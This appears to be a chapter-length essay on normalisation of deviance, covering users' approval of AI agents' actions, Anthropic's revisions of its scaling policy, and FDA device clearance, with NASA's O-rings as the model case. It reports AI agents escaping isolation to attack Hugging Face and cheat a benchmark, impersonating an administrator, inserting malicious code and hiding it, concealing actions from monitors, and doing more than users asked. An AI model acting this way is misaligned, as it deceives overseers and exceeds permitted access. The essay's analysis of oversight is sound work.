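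In its February report, Anthropic described the agent's own questions as an important kind of oversight, since Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But the mode that is now the default "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", according to the documentation. The agent still asks when the user's request requires it.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

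In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. In August the figure was 97 percent. The two figures may not show a trend, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same kinds of user or prompt both times, and the models changed in between.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention either. If one command in 200 should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 percent. To find out what people do when a prompt is dangerous, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work with the agent in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run.

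The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also gives the number of cases where the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

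Together, the tester and the check would have stopped 943 of the commands, only six more than the check stopped alone.

The testers weren't working on their own code, though, and had no files to lose. A person whose own customer database is at risk may read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated, so real users might also do worse. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger.

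### Tired today or changed for good

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is a more direct measure of approval fatigue than the usage logs provide. The automated check didn't get worse as sessions went on.

Fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking through prompts faster.

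Most testers missed the clearly dangerous command among the routine ones, most likely because they weren't reading it and so weren't comparing it with any baseline. Airport screeners likewise miss more weapons when weapons are rare, and here there was only one dangerous command in a whole session. Even a person with a shifted baseline should notice a sudden jump from routine commands to a dangerous one, so a tester who approves a destructive command at prompt 60 hasn't necessarily come to think that such commands are normal.

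To find out whether the decline lasts, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and plant the dangerous command at the start of a session, before they are tired. If people catch 17 percent every morning, the decline is fatigue that goes away overnight, but if the morning figure falls from month to month, the change is longer-lasting. Claude Code users have had plenty of exposure, averaging 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later analysis by Anthropic.

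Even a falling morning figure could reflect either a change in habit or a change in norms. To tell which, the researchers could show people the command afterwards and ask whether they would allow it. People who are horrified have kept their old standard but stopped applying it, while those who see nothing wrong have adopted a new one.

The February data on automatic approval covers months rather than hours, so it comes closer to showing a lasting change. But it records only which setting people used, so it can't show what they would have thought of that setting when they began. Combining the two datasets doesn't fill this gap, because neither includes people's memories of how they used to work.

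### Compared with which reviewer?

In its March article, Anthropic wrote that the automated check was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action by hand, because it missed 17 percent of the overreaching actions in a test set. Anthropic said that the check was meant mainly for the first group and could not simply replace careful review of high-stakes systems.

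The 17 percent figure is rough because the set contained only 52 real actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic had also picked some of the actions because an employee had refused them, so people had already caught part of the set.

In August, Anthropic asked whether the mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and no longer compared it with a careful reviewer. The experiment had no group of testers told to look out for dangerous commands, and no group working on systems they cared about, so nobody knows how many of those commands a careful reviewer would have caught, and the statement from March has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

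Anthropic replies that real reviewers miss far more than the check does. This is a strong argument for the choice it faced in August, because a default should suit the people who will actually use it. If most of them approve nearly everything, an imperfect check will protect them better than another prompt. Anthropic had already disclosed users' behaviour in March, when it published the 93 percent figure in the same article as the warning.

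The average user is a poor long-term standard, however, because the standard falls as people pay less attention. If the testers had caught 5 percent, a check that caught 20 percent would have passed. Fishery managers who use the stocks of the 1980s as their target have the same problem. How people treat the prompts also depends partly on how the prompts are designed, so Anthropic could have compared the check with a better-designed review that interrupts people less often and explains more.

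It is harder to call this normalisation of deviance, which would mean that Anthropic lowered a standard without noticing. Anthropic explained the change publicly, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it had recommended running the mode in isolated environments, where an agent can't reach anything important. The August announcement doesn't repeat that advice, but Anthropic had strengthened the check by then.

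Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. It reports that users on its business plans who use automated checking submit about 25 percent more code changes. Some of its other evidence is weaker than the experiment, including a comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those sessions, 6.3 percent with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent with automated checking. But people chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures exclude sessions that weren't flagged.

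Anthropic invited outside firms to do some of the testing. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the check. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of several Claude models through instructions hidden in what the agent reads, and no attempt succeeded under automated checking. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average against the latest Claude models with every check bypassed, so most of that protection came from the models themselves.

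The October extension goes beyond the evidence. The new default covers most Claude apps, which people use for many things besides programming, while Anthropic describes the data in its August article as specific to Claude Code. Anthropic had noted in February that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it, but an email can't be tested after it has been sent.

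### Rejected plans and borrowed arguments

Users still judge what agents do. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual actions. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, when changing course is still easy. People may therefore have shifted their attention from the actions to the plan, which would be sensible.

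The 39 percent rejection rate includes requests for changes. Users can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and say what should change. A programmer who likes most of a plan but wants one alteration picks the third option, which counts as a rejection. The rate is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch a dangerous one.

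An experiment from October 2026 suggests that even attentive experts may defer a great deal. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code. At each of several decisions there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. On the analytical decisions they went with the agent's option 86 percent of the time, where chance would give 50, according to Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

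Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the analysts' trust was warranted. Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. People can remember their decisions well but misjudge how much the agent contributed to them. If that is common, users who are asked how much control they have handed over will underestimate it.

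The customers in Vorwerck's article use automated checking for some tasks and not others. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns it off when he works on production systems and verifies each action by hand, because a mistake could be catastrophic. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer who uses it for all his programming switches back to manual checking when the agent is about to comment on a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health has set it never to approve messages to other people, but he says that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

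At least the first two are checking less where a mistake would be minor and more where it would be serious, as we would expect of people whose trust is warranted. They are also experienced engineers whom a vendor chose to quote.

### How reliable the agents are

How much users should trust agents depends on how often the agents go wrong, and outside researchers have measured this across several vendors. Playtech's Romanian news report *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes one such study, *Overeager Coding Agents*, which covered about 7,500 runs. Claude Code and its rivals from OpenAI and Google went beyond what the user had asked for in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs. For OpenHands, which is designed to ask before it continues, the range was 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

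In one comparison, the researchers removed one sentence in the instructions about getting the user's consent, and Claude Code's rate rose from zero to 17.1 percent. Changing the underlying model within one tool changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. A user who spent six months learning to trust one combination of tool and model may therefore know little about the next, yet her permission settings stay the same after an update.

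*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a second study in the same report, tested three agents on 2,208 vague requests about running computer systems. Between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of runs broke at least one limit. Because the requests were deliberately vague, these rates are not estimates for everyday work, but they make it hard to argue that agents had become reliable enough in general to need no checking.

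GitHub moved its Copilot agent in the same direction, but more cautiously. It made a similar automated check generally available on 26 October, according to Thomas's *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*. A model approves the actions it classes as clearly safe, and every other action still waits for a person, whereas Claude Code usually sends a blocked action back to the agent. With GitHub's design, users should see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them should be worth reading, but it is an open question whether users will read them better.

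In November, Anthropic also offered to automate a later check. Its Claude Ship service, still in testing, can approve routine changes to a company's code without human approval if the company's policy allows it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged between June and September, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent.

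An error rate that falls as checking becomes lighter is the kind of evidence needed to justify trust. But the total number of errors also affects people. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40 percent, the team reversed 20 percent more changes than before. Those reversals include only faults that somebody found. Anthropic itself warns that the service may miss bugs and security holes, and recommends that most customers start by letting it observe.

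### Fractions without the assistant

Approval logs can't show whether people could go back to doing the work themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, and compared the risk to a boiling frog. Two of the researchers, Grace Liu and Rachit Dubey, had also worked on the frozen-lake experiment.

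In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first twelve, one group had an AI assistant that had been given the answers, so they could get a solution just by typing "answer?". That group then lost the assistant without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. The second experiment repeated this with a short test at the beginning, and the third used reading comprehension.

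| Final problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the assistant solved fewer problems once it was gone. They also skipped more, though in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could meet that threshold with the assistant's help but not without it. The pretest removed this bias, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

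In the second experiment, the losses were concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so existing differences between the people in these groups may explain the result.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant which finishes a task in seconds changes how long people expect the task to take, so unaided work starts to feel slow. Each use would then make the next more attractive. This would be a small example of a shifting baseline, but they offer it as a possible explanation and didn't test it. Two simpler explanations are that the control group had practised on a dozen problems while many in the other group had copied answers, and that losing a helpful tool without warning is annoying. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes,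 with the test straight afterwards, so the effect might be gone by the next day or might build up over years.

The boiling frog comparison refers to that possible build-up, in which each request for help seems harmless until the total loss is hard to reverse. The experiments don't test whether people notice such a change. Participants gained and lost the assistant abruptly, no comparison group received gradually increasing help, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought their own ability or patience had changed. They could easily add that question to the second experiment, which began with three problems that participants attempted without help. At the end, researchers could ask participants how well they had done on those problems and compare the answers with their actual results.

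## AI developers: revised standards and the incidents of 2026

Users rarely write down what they expect of an AI agent, so it is hard to prove that their expectations have slipped. But AI developers publish their safety policies and keep the old versions, so anyone can compare them. If a policy has become looser, we still can't tell from the comparison whether the company drifted into the change or chose it. People who suspect drift usually point to NASA in the years before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger*.

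### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. The design didn't allow for any damage to the rings, but after some flights engineers found that the gas had eroded them. In her study of normalisation of deviance at NASA, Diane Vaughan found that the agency went through the same steps each time:

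1. A flight or a test produced a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledged the possible danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

When the next damaged ring turned up, reviewers now compared it with the damage they had accepted last time instead of the original design. This corresponds to α = 1 in the adaptive-baseline model. Hypothetically, if one review accepts 1 millimetre of erosion and the next ring has lost 1.3, the engineers have to justify only the extra 0.3.

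The shuttle engineers had reasons for each decision. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Some incidents looked like flukes, and others happened so often that engineers took them as a sign the machine was working as predicted. One fix was a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

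Everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but Vaughan writes that senior officials depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so the same conclusion passed upwards through one review after another. On a cold morning in January 1986, the rings were too stiff to seal the joint, and all seven crew members died.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, complained that NASA had taken the success of earlier flights as evidence of safety. *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft test engineer, repeats his observation that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at 1 in 100.

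The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79 percent. If the managers were right, it was almost 100 percent. The clean record therefore did little to show which estimate was better. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

### From O-rings to agents

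In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. He was concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes him as arguing that companies let agents take consequential actions based on untrusted text, find that it usually goes well, and then lower their guard or drop human oversight. He says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison worries that nobody will care until such an attack causes real economic harm and makes headlines.

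Agents have a longer record than the space shuttle. If a product has completed a million tasks and somebody would have noticed the failures, its developer knows a good deal about its ordinary mistakes. But a million tasks without an attacker provide very little evidence about how it will perform when there is one, and some of the evidence goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

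The weak point of the NASA comparison is that people chose the case because it ended in disaster. The shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, so NASA must have accepted a great many that never hurt anyone. If it accepted 500 and two of them destroyed a shuttle, acceptance led to disaster in 0.4 percent of cases, and knowing only that an organisation had accepted an anomaly would give little reason to predict a catastrophe. By Vaughan's own account, NASA always halted flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but those decisions didn't become famous.

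The loss of *Columbia* in 2003 gives the argument a little more support, though it involved the same agency as the first case. This time insulating foam, which had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, caused the damage, and the investigators found largely the same organisational causes.

AI also lacks a written specification like NASA's, which ruled out the damage from the start. Many companies that sell agents never set a rule for how much an agent may do unchecked, so they can't have departed from one. The comparison with NASA works best where a developer set a standard in advance and later changed it.

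### A pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such standard, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out in advance which safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous, for example if they could help amateurs build biological weapons. The first version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

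By February 2026 the wording was very different.

| | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Some company plans that don't depend on rivals, plus recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
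| When Anthropic would hold back | If a model in training matched one that needed stronger security than the company had in place | If it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all rivals with such models had strong safeguards |
| Way out | A footnote: it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | With a clear lead, the delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has one |

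The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem like that of the two software firms described earlier. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) adds that it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. And no single company could provide some of the protections that later thresholds might require, including security against the most capable states,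 which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also mention the argument that the old rules gave a company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would bring it expensive duties or a pause.

Their first reaction to the rewrite was negative, mostly because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that Anthropic would still largely grade its own work. They became more favourable after a closer look. Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection, it had promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and they had doubted that it would ever really pause. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a promise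 it wouldn't follow.

Others were angrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

### Drift or open revision?

People seem to have noticed what changed in the February rewrite. Anthropic announced it, gave its reasons and left the old versions online, and critics compared the new text with the old within days or weeks. The rewrite also fits the collective-action explanation, since Anthropic dropped a limit that bound only itself and recommended limits for the whole industry.

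Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's lobbying for those wider limits fell short of what its own argument required. In October 2026, after a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos.

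The longer history of the policy is less clear-cut. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of revisions, and the log, the policy's own list of changes and Williams and Freund's footnotes together give this sequence:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version, with an exception to its restrictions for an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | The exception widens to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards; the interval between full tests grows from three months to six; a model's ability to copy itself and adapt no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically |
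| May 2025 | The stronger security standard no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | The general pledge to pause disappears |
| April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause; an outside trust gains the power to request external review |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Several of the revisions before 2026 loosened some part of a developer's standards. Anthropic made one of them in May 2025, the same month it first put its stronger safeguards into effect, and called the revision minor.

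The move to a longer test interval resembles Vaughan's sequence on a small scale. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, acknowledged and reviewed the delay, judged the risk minimal, and wrote a longer interval into the next version. It said that a short deadline led to rushed testing, which may well be correct. But NASA's engineers also had plausible reasons, so having a good reason for each step doesn't settle whether the sequence as a whole is drift.

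Anthropic's old policy required the company to show how it had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to an acceptable level if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

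Feynman had described how NASA altered its safety criteria, "often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could still go ahead on time. The parallel is uncomfortable, but Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and its new policy includes sabotage as a danger in its own right. The company did give up the duty to show, at the lower threshold, that the risk was acceptable.

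Normalisation can happen even when a problem is widely known, as the O-ring problem was at NASA. To prevent it, someone with the power to say no has to compare the latest exception with the original standard. Outsiders could make that comparison for Anthropic because the documents are public, but they had no power to stop the change. The board had that power and approved the change. The February rewrite is best described as an open revision under competitive pressure, while some of the smaller earlier steps could have been drift, learning or both.

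Revisions are also becoming more frequent. The second version came thirteen months after the first, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fourth revision in under five months. Few people probably compare each revision with the 2023 text.

Even people who remember the old pledge disagree about what it was. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, maintains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that. One critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

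The documents partly support both sides, because version 2.2 made the promise on its first page and put the exception in footnote 17. Someone who had read only the summary would have started with a stricter baseline than the company's lawyers. The disagreement may come less from forgetting than from people having started with different baselines.

### Safer than which model?

Developers also judge new models by comparing them with old ones, and the choice of old model can hide a trend or reveal it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran a full safety assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be fully assessed. One way to qualify was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method.

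If each new model doubled effective compute and Anthropic compared it only with its immediate predecessor, the ratio would always be two and would never trigger a full assessment. The rule instead used the last fully assessed model as the baseline, so the second doubling would bring the ratio to four and trigger one. It also set a time limit of six months' worth of improvements. A developer can therefore use relative comparisons without missing gradual change, provided that it adds up the small steps until the next full assessment.

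The promise to report on every model clearly beyond Opus 4.5 goes further because that reference point is fixed. Under version 3.0, between risk reports, the company mainly compares new models with those in the latest report, which is at most about six months old. The reports themselves must assess the absolute level of risk, including any that remains after safeguards, so the company still has to judge risk independently of the previous model.

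Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines the two approaches. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models partly because of its experience with earlier ones. This is reasonable evidence, and Anthropic supports it with others kinds, such as tests of the current models and experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour. But the argument from experience is the part of the case that most resembles NASA's reliance on safe flights. Anthropic lists as a limitation that a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case the record of smaller models would be a poor guide. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

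Such assessments rely heavily on words like "low" and "somewhat unlikely", and a change of word is hard to interpret. If a company's safety documents rate the risk of misalignment as "very low" for one model and "low" for its successor, the newer model may be more dangerous, or the company may have redefined its terms or become less sure of its assessment. The word could also stay the same while the risk grew, if the company stretched the scale to fit. A company could remove most of the doubt by rating the old model again on the new scale and publishing both ratings.

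The August report has a section on changes to the policy since the previous risk report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A reader has to work backwards through older versions of the policy to see how far the thresholds have moved since 2023.

### What the Hugging Face attack interrupted

Premise 4 of the argument about AI is that no event restores the older baseline. An event in July 2026 might have done so. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a standard set of problems and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. But they found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

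Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the findings of an investigation by METR, which took no payment from OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They had worked out a method of cheating on any problem in the set, though many people had wrongly assumed they were after the answers to their own test problems.

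Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped and perhaps left notes for each other. Her job is to study these systems, and she was wrong by a factor of several hundred, so most other people's idea of what agents did in July was probably even further out of date. However, her surprise at the present state of the technology doesn't show that she had forgotten an earlier one.

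There had been earlier signs. Before July, OpenAI agents under evaluation had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May, some of them began editing under a name that looked the same as an administrator's but contained one Cyrillic letter. Techdirt writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public in September. Other OpenAI agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems before the attack on Hugging Face.

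It matters a great deal whether anyone at OpenAI reviewed these episodes, judged them tolerable and continued, because those are the middle steps in Vaughan's sequence. We can't tell from METR's investigation, which mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own handling of the matter. The *Columbia* investigators, by contrast, could read years of NASA's decisions.

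The public response was strong. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development. Later that month, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, even though this incident was far smaller than hundreds of agents attacking another company. After July, at least, OpenAI wasn't treating small escapes as normal.

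This counts against premise 4, but only while the reaction lasts. After *Challenger*, NASA began to track every anomaly, brought engineers into the final reviews before each flight and promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. Vaughan reports that some of the ordered changes to the safety offices never fully happened and that later budget decisions undid others. *Columbia* broke up 17 years after *Challenger*. Vaughan also writes that attention generally fades after accidents as daily work takes over.

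### October to December

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. By then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had tightened security and barred internet access, the route the model had used in September. It had also had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the flaws they found. These steps addressed the fault that led to the pause, so OpenAI didn't just wait for people to lose interest. But the public learned of the restart too late to object to it.

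In the same week, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face incident alone had made headlines for weeks, but this figure appeared at the end of a news report about something else. That may be an early sign that people are getting used to such incidents, or it may be because most of the cases were minor. A fair comparison would need to consider their severity as well as their number. Two months is also a short time in which to look for fading attention,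 since attention at NASA took years to fade.

Anthropic then slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in general releases, but *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) and *Anthropic* (HuffPost Greece, 2026) both specify pre-training. Unlike a pause in releases, a delay in pre-training wouldn't keep finished models from customers, because it affects only a model that doesn't exist yet.

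According to Mathur, Amodei denied that any incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the security and alignment standard it wanted to meet before training, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week delay, nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, is evidence against a steady drift away from its old standards. It also weakens the claim that competition prevents a company from acting alone, although six weeks may be about the longest delay competition allows. The commitment differs from the old one, however. Version 2.2 would have required training to stop until particular safeguards were in place, however long that took. The new delay has a planned end, though HuffPost Greece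 reports that Anthropic may extend it if, in its own judgment, it hasn't made enough progress by January.

### Ordinary security failures

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) interpret the events of the summer mainly as failures of security and organisation. Many AI safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment that will worsen as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while many security professionals saw companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly agree with the security professionals. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them adequately. They don't think these methods will be enough as agents improve, so they also want liability for what a company's agents do, standards for how AI companies are run, and more research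 on control.

Their explanation differs from normalisation of deviance in that Vaughan's engineers started with a standard and slowly loosened it. If OpenAI never put adequate controls in place, its older practices would offer no better standard to return to, and the remedy would be to adopt the precautions that security teams elsewhere already use. Both explanations can be true, for instance if a company starts with weak controls and takes each month without a disaster as proof that they are strong enough.

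Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they still think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers will emerge gradually enough for society to respond. The agents misbehaved, left plenty of traces and caused a fierce public reaction while they were still far from doing serious harm. On this view, small failures work as warnings, unlike in the O-ring case.

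That depends on the failures staying visible. In a separate incident, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to help get it approved. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute's security alarm went off because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides a user's location. An agent that avoided that obvious mistake might have gone unnoticed for longer.

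Most of this record omits failures that companies catch early. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems in 2026, and Amodei thought AI-assisted searches were finding problems on a similar scale across the industry. Some of Anthropic's problems may have arisen because staff gradually stopped following rules, but most may have been ordinary software bugs. If many were lapses that someone caught and corrected, then slow drift is common and usually harmless, and *Challenger* is not typical of how it ends.

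It is even harder to find out what employees thought at the time. Vaughan had analyses that NASA's engineers wrote before the launch, so she could show that they sincerely believed the O-rings were safe. For AI companies, outsiders mostly have announcements written after a decision. Minutes of the meetings where staff discussed the wiki incident, or decided that the threshold for automated research was too low, would show whether anyone brought up the older standard and what the others replied.

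## Regulators and officials: approval by comparison with the last step

AI companies can loosen their own standards, which is one reason to want governments to set them instead. But a legal standard can also move with every approval if officials approve each product because it resembles the last one. This can happen even if nobody forgets anything. The clearest example is a US rule for medical devices.

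### Substantial equivalence

In 1976 Congress divided medical devices into three classes: low-risk products such as toothbrushes (class I), moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps (class II) and high-risk ones such as some implants (class III). It intended class III devices to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Manufacturers of other devices could use the 510(k) route by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have entered the market the same way, and so may its own predicate, in a chain going back to devices sold before 1976.

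Suppose that 3 percent of patients with a hypothetical hip implant need another operation within five years. The FDA clears a successor whose rate is one-twentieth higher, at 3.15 percent, because nobody can detect such a small difference. If every later model is also one-twentieth worse than the last, the thirtieth successor has a rate of 13 percent, although no single step added more than about 0.6 percentage points. Like the reviewers at NASA, the FDA would have compared each case with the last one it accepted.

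### The hip with 95 ancestors

One real implant did reach about 13 percent, but by a different path. In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip, without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the hip's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices. They used FDA documents, some of which they had to request under freedom of information law.

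The chain ended at three hip implants from before 1976, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). All three had gone out of use long before 2008, because patients who had them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other implants. The ASR XL also had what the researchers called a split predicate. Its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large head each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them.

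So the case is weaker evidence that small steps add up than it seems from the number 95, because the chain began with poor devices and its last step may have been a large one. Clearance made sense only if somebody had properly tested an implant somewhere along the chain, but nobody was required to check whether this had happened.

The problem showed up in surgeons' registries, which record how implants perform regardless of which earlier devices they were compared with for approval. In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, Australia's registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate at about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide the next year. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties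 in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) recounts that in May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products were performing in patients.

### What a trial can detect

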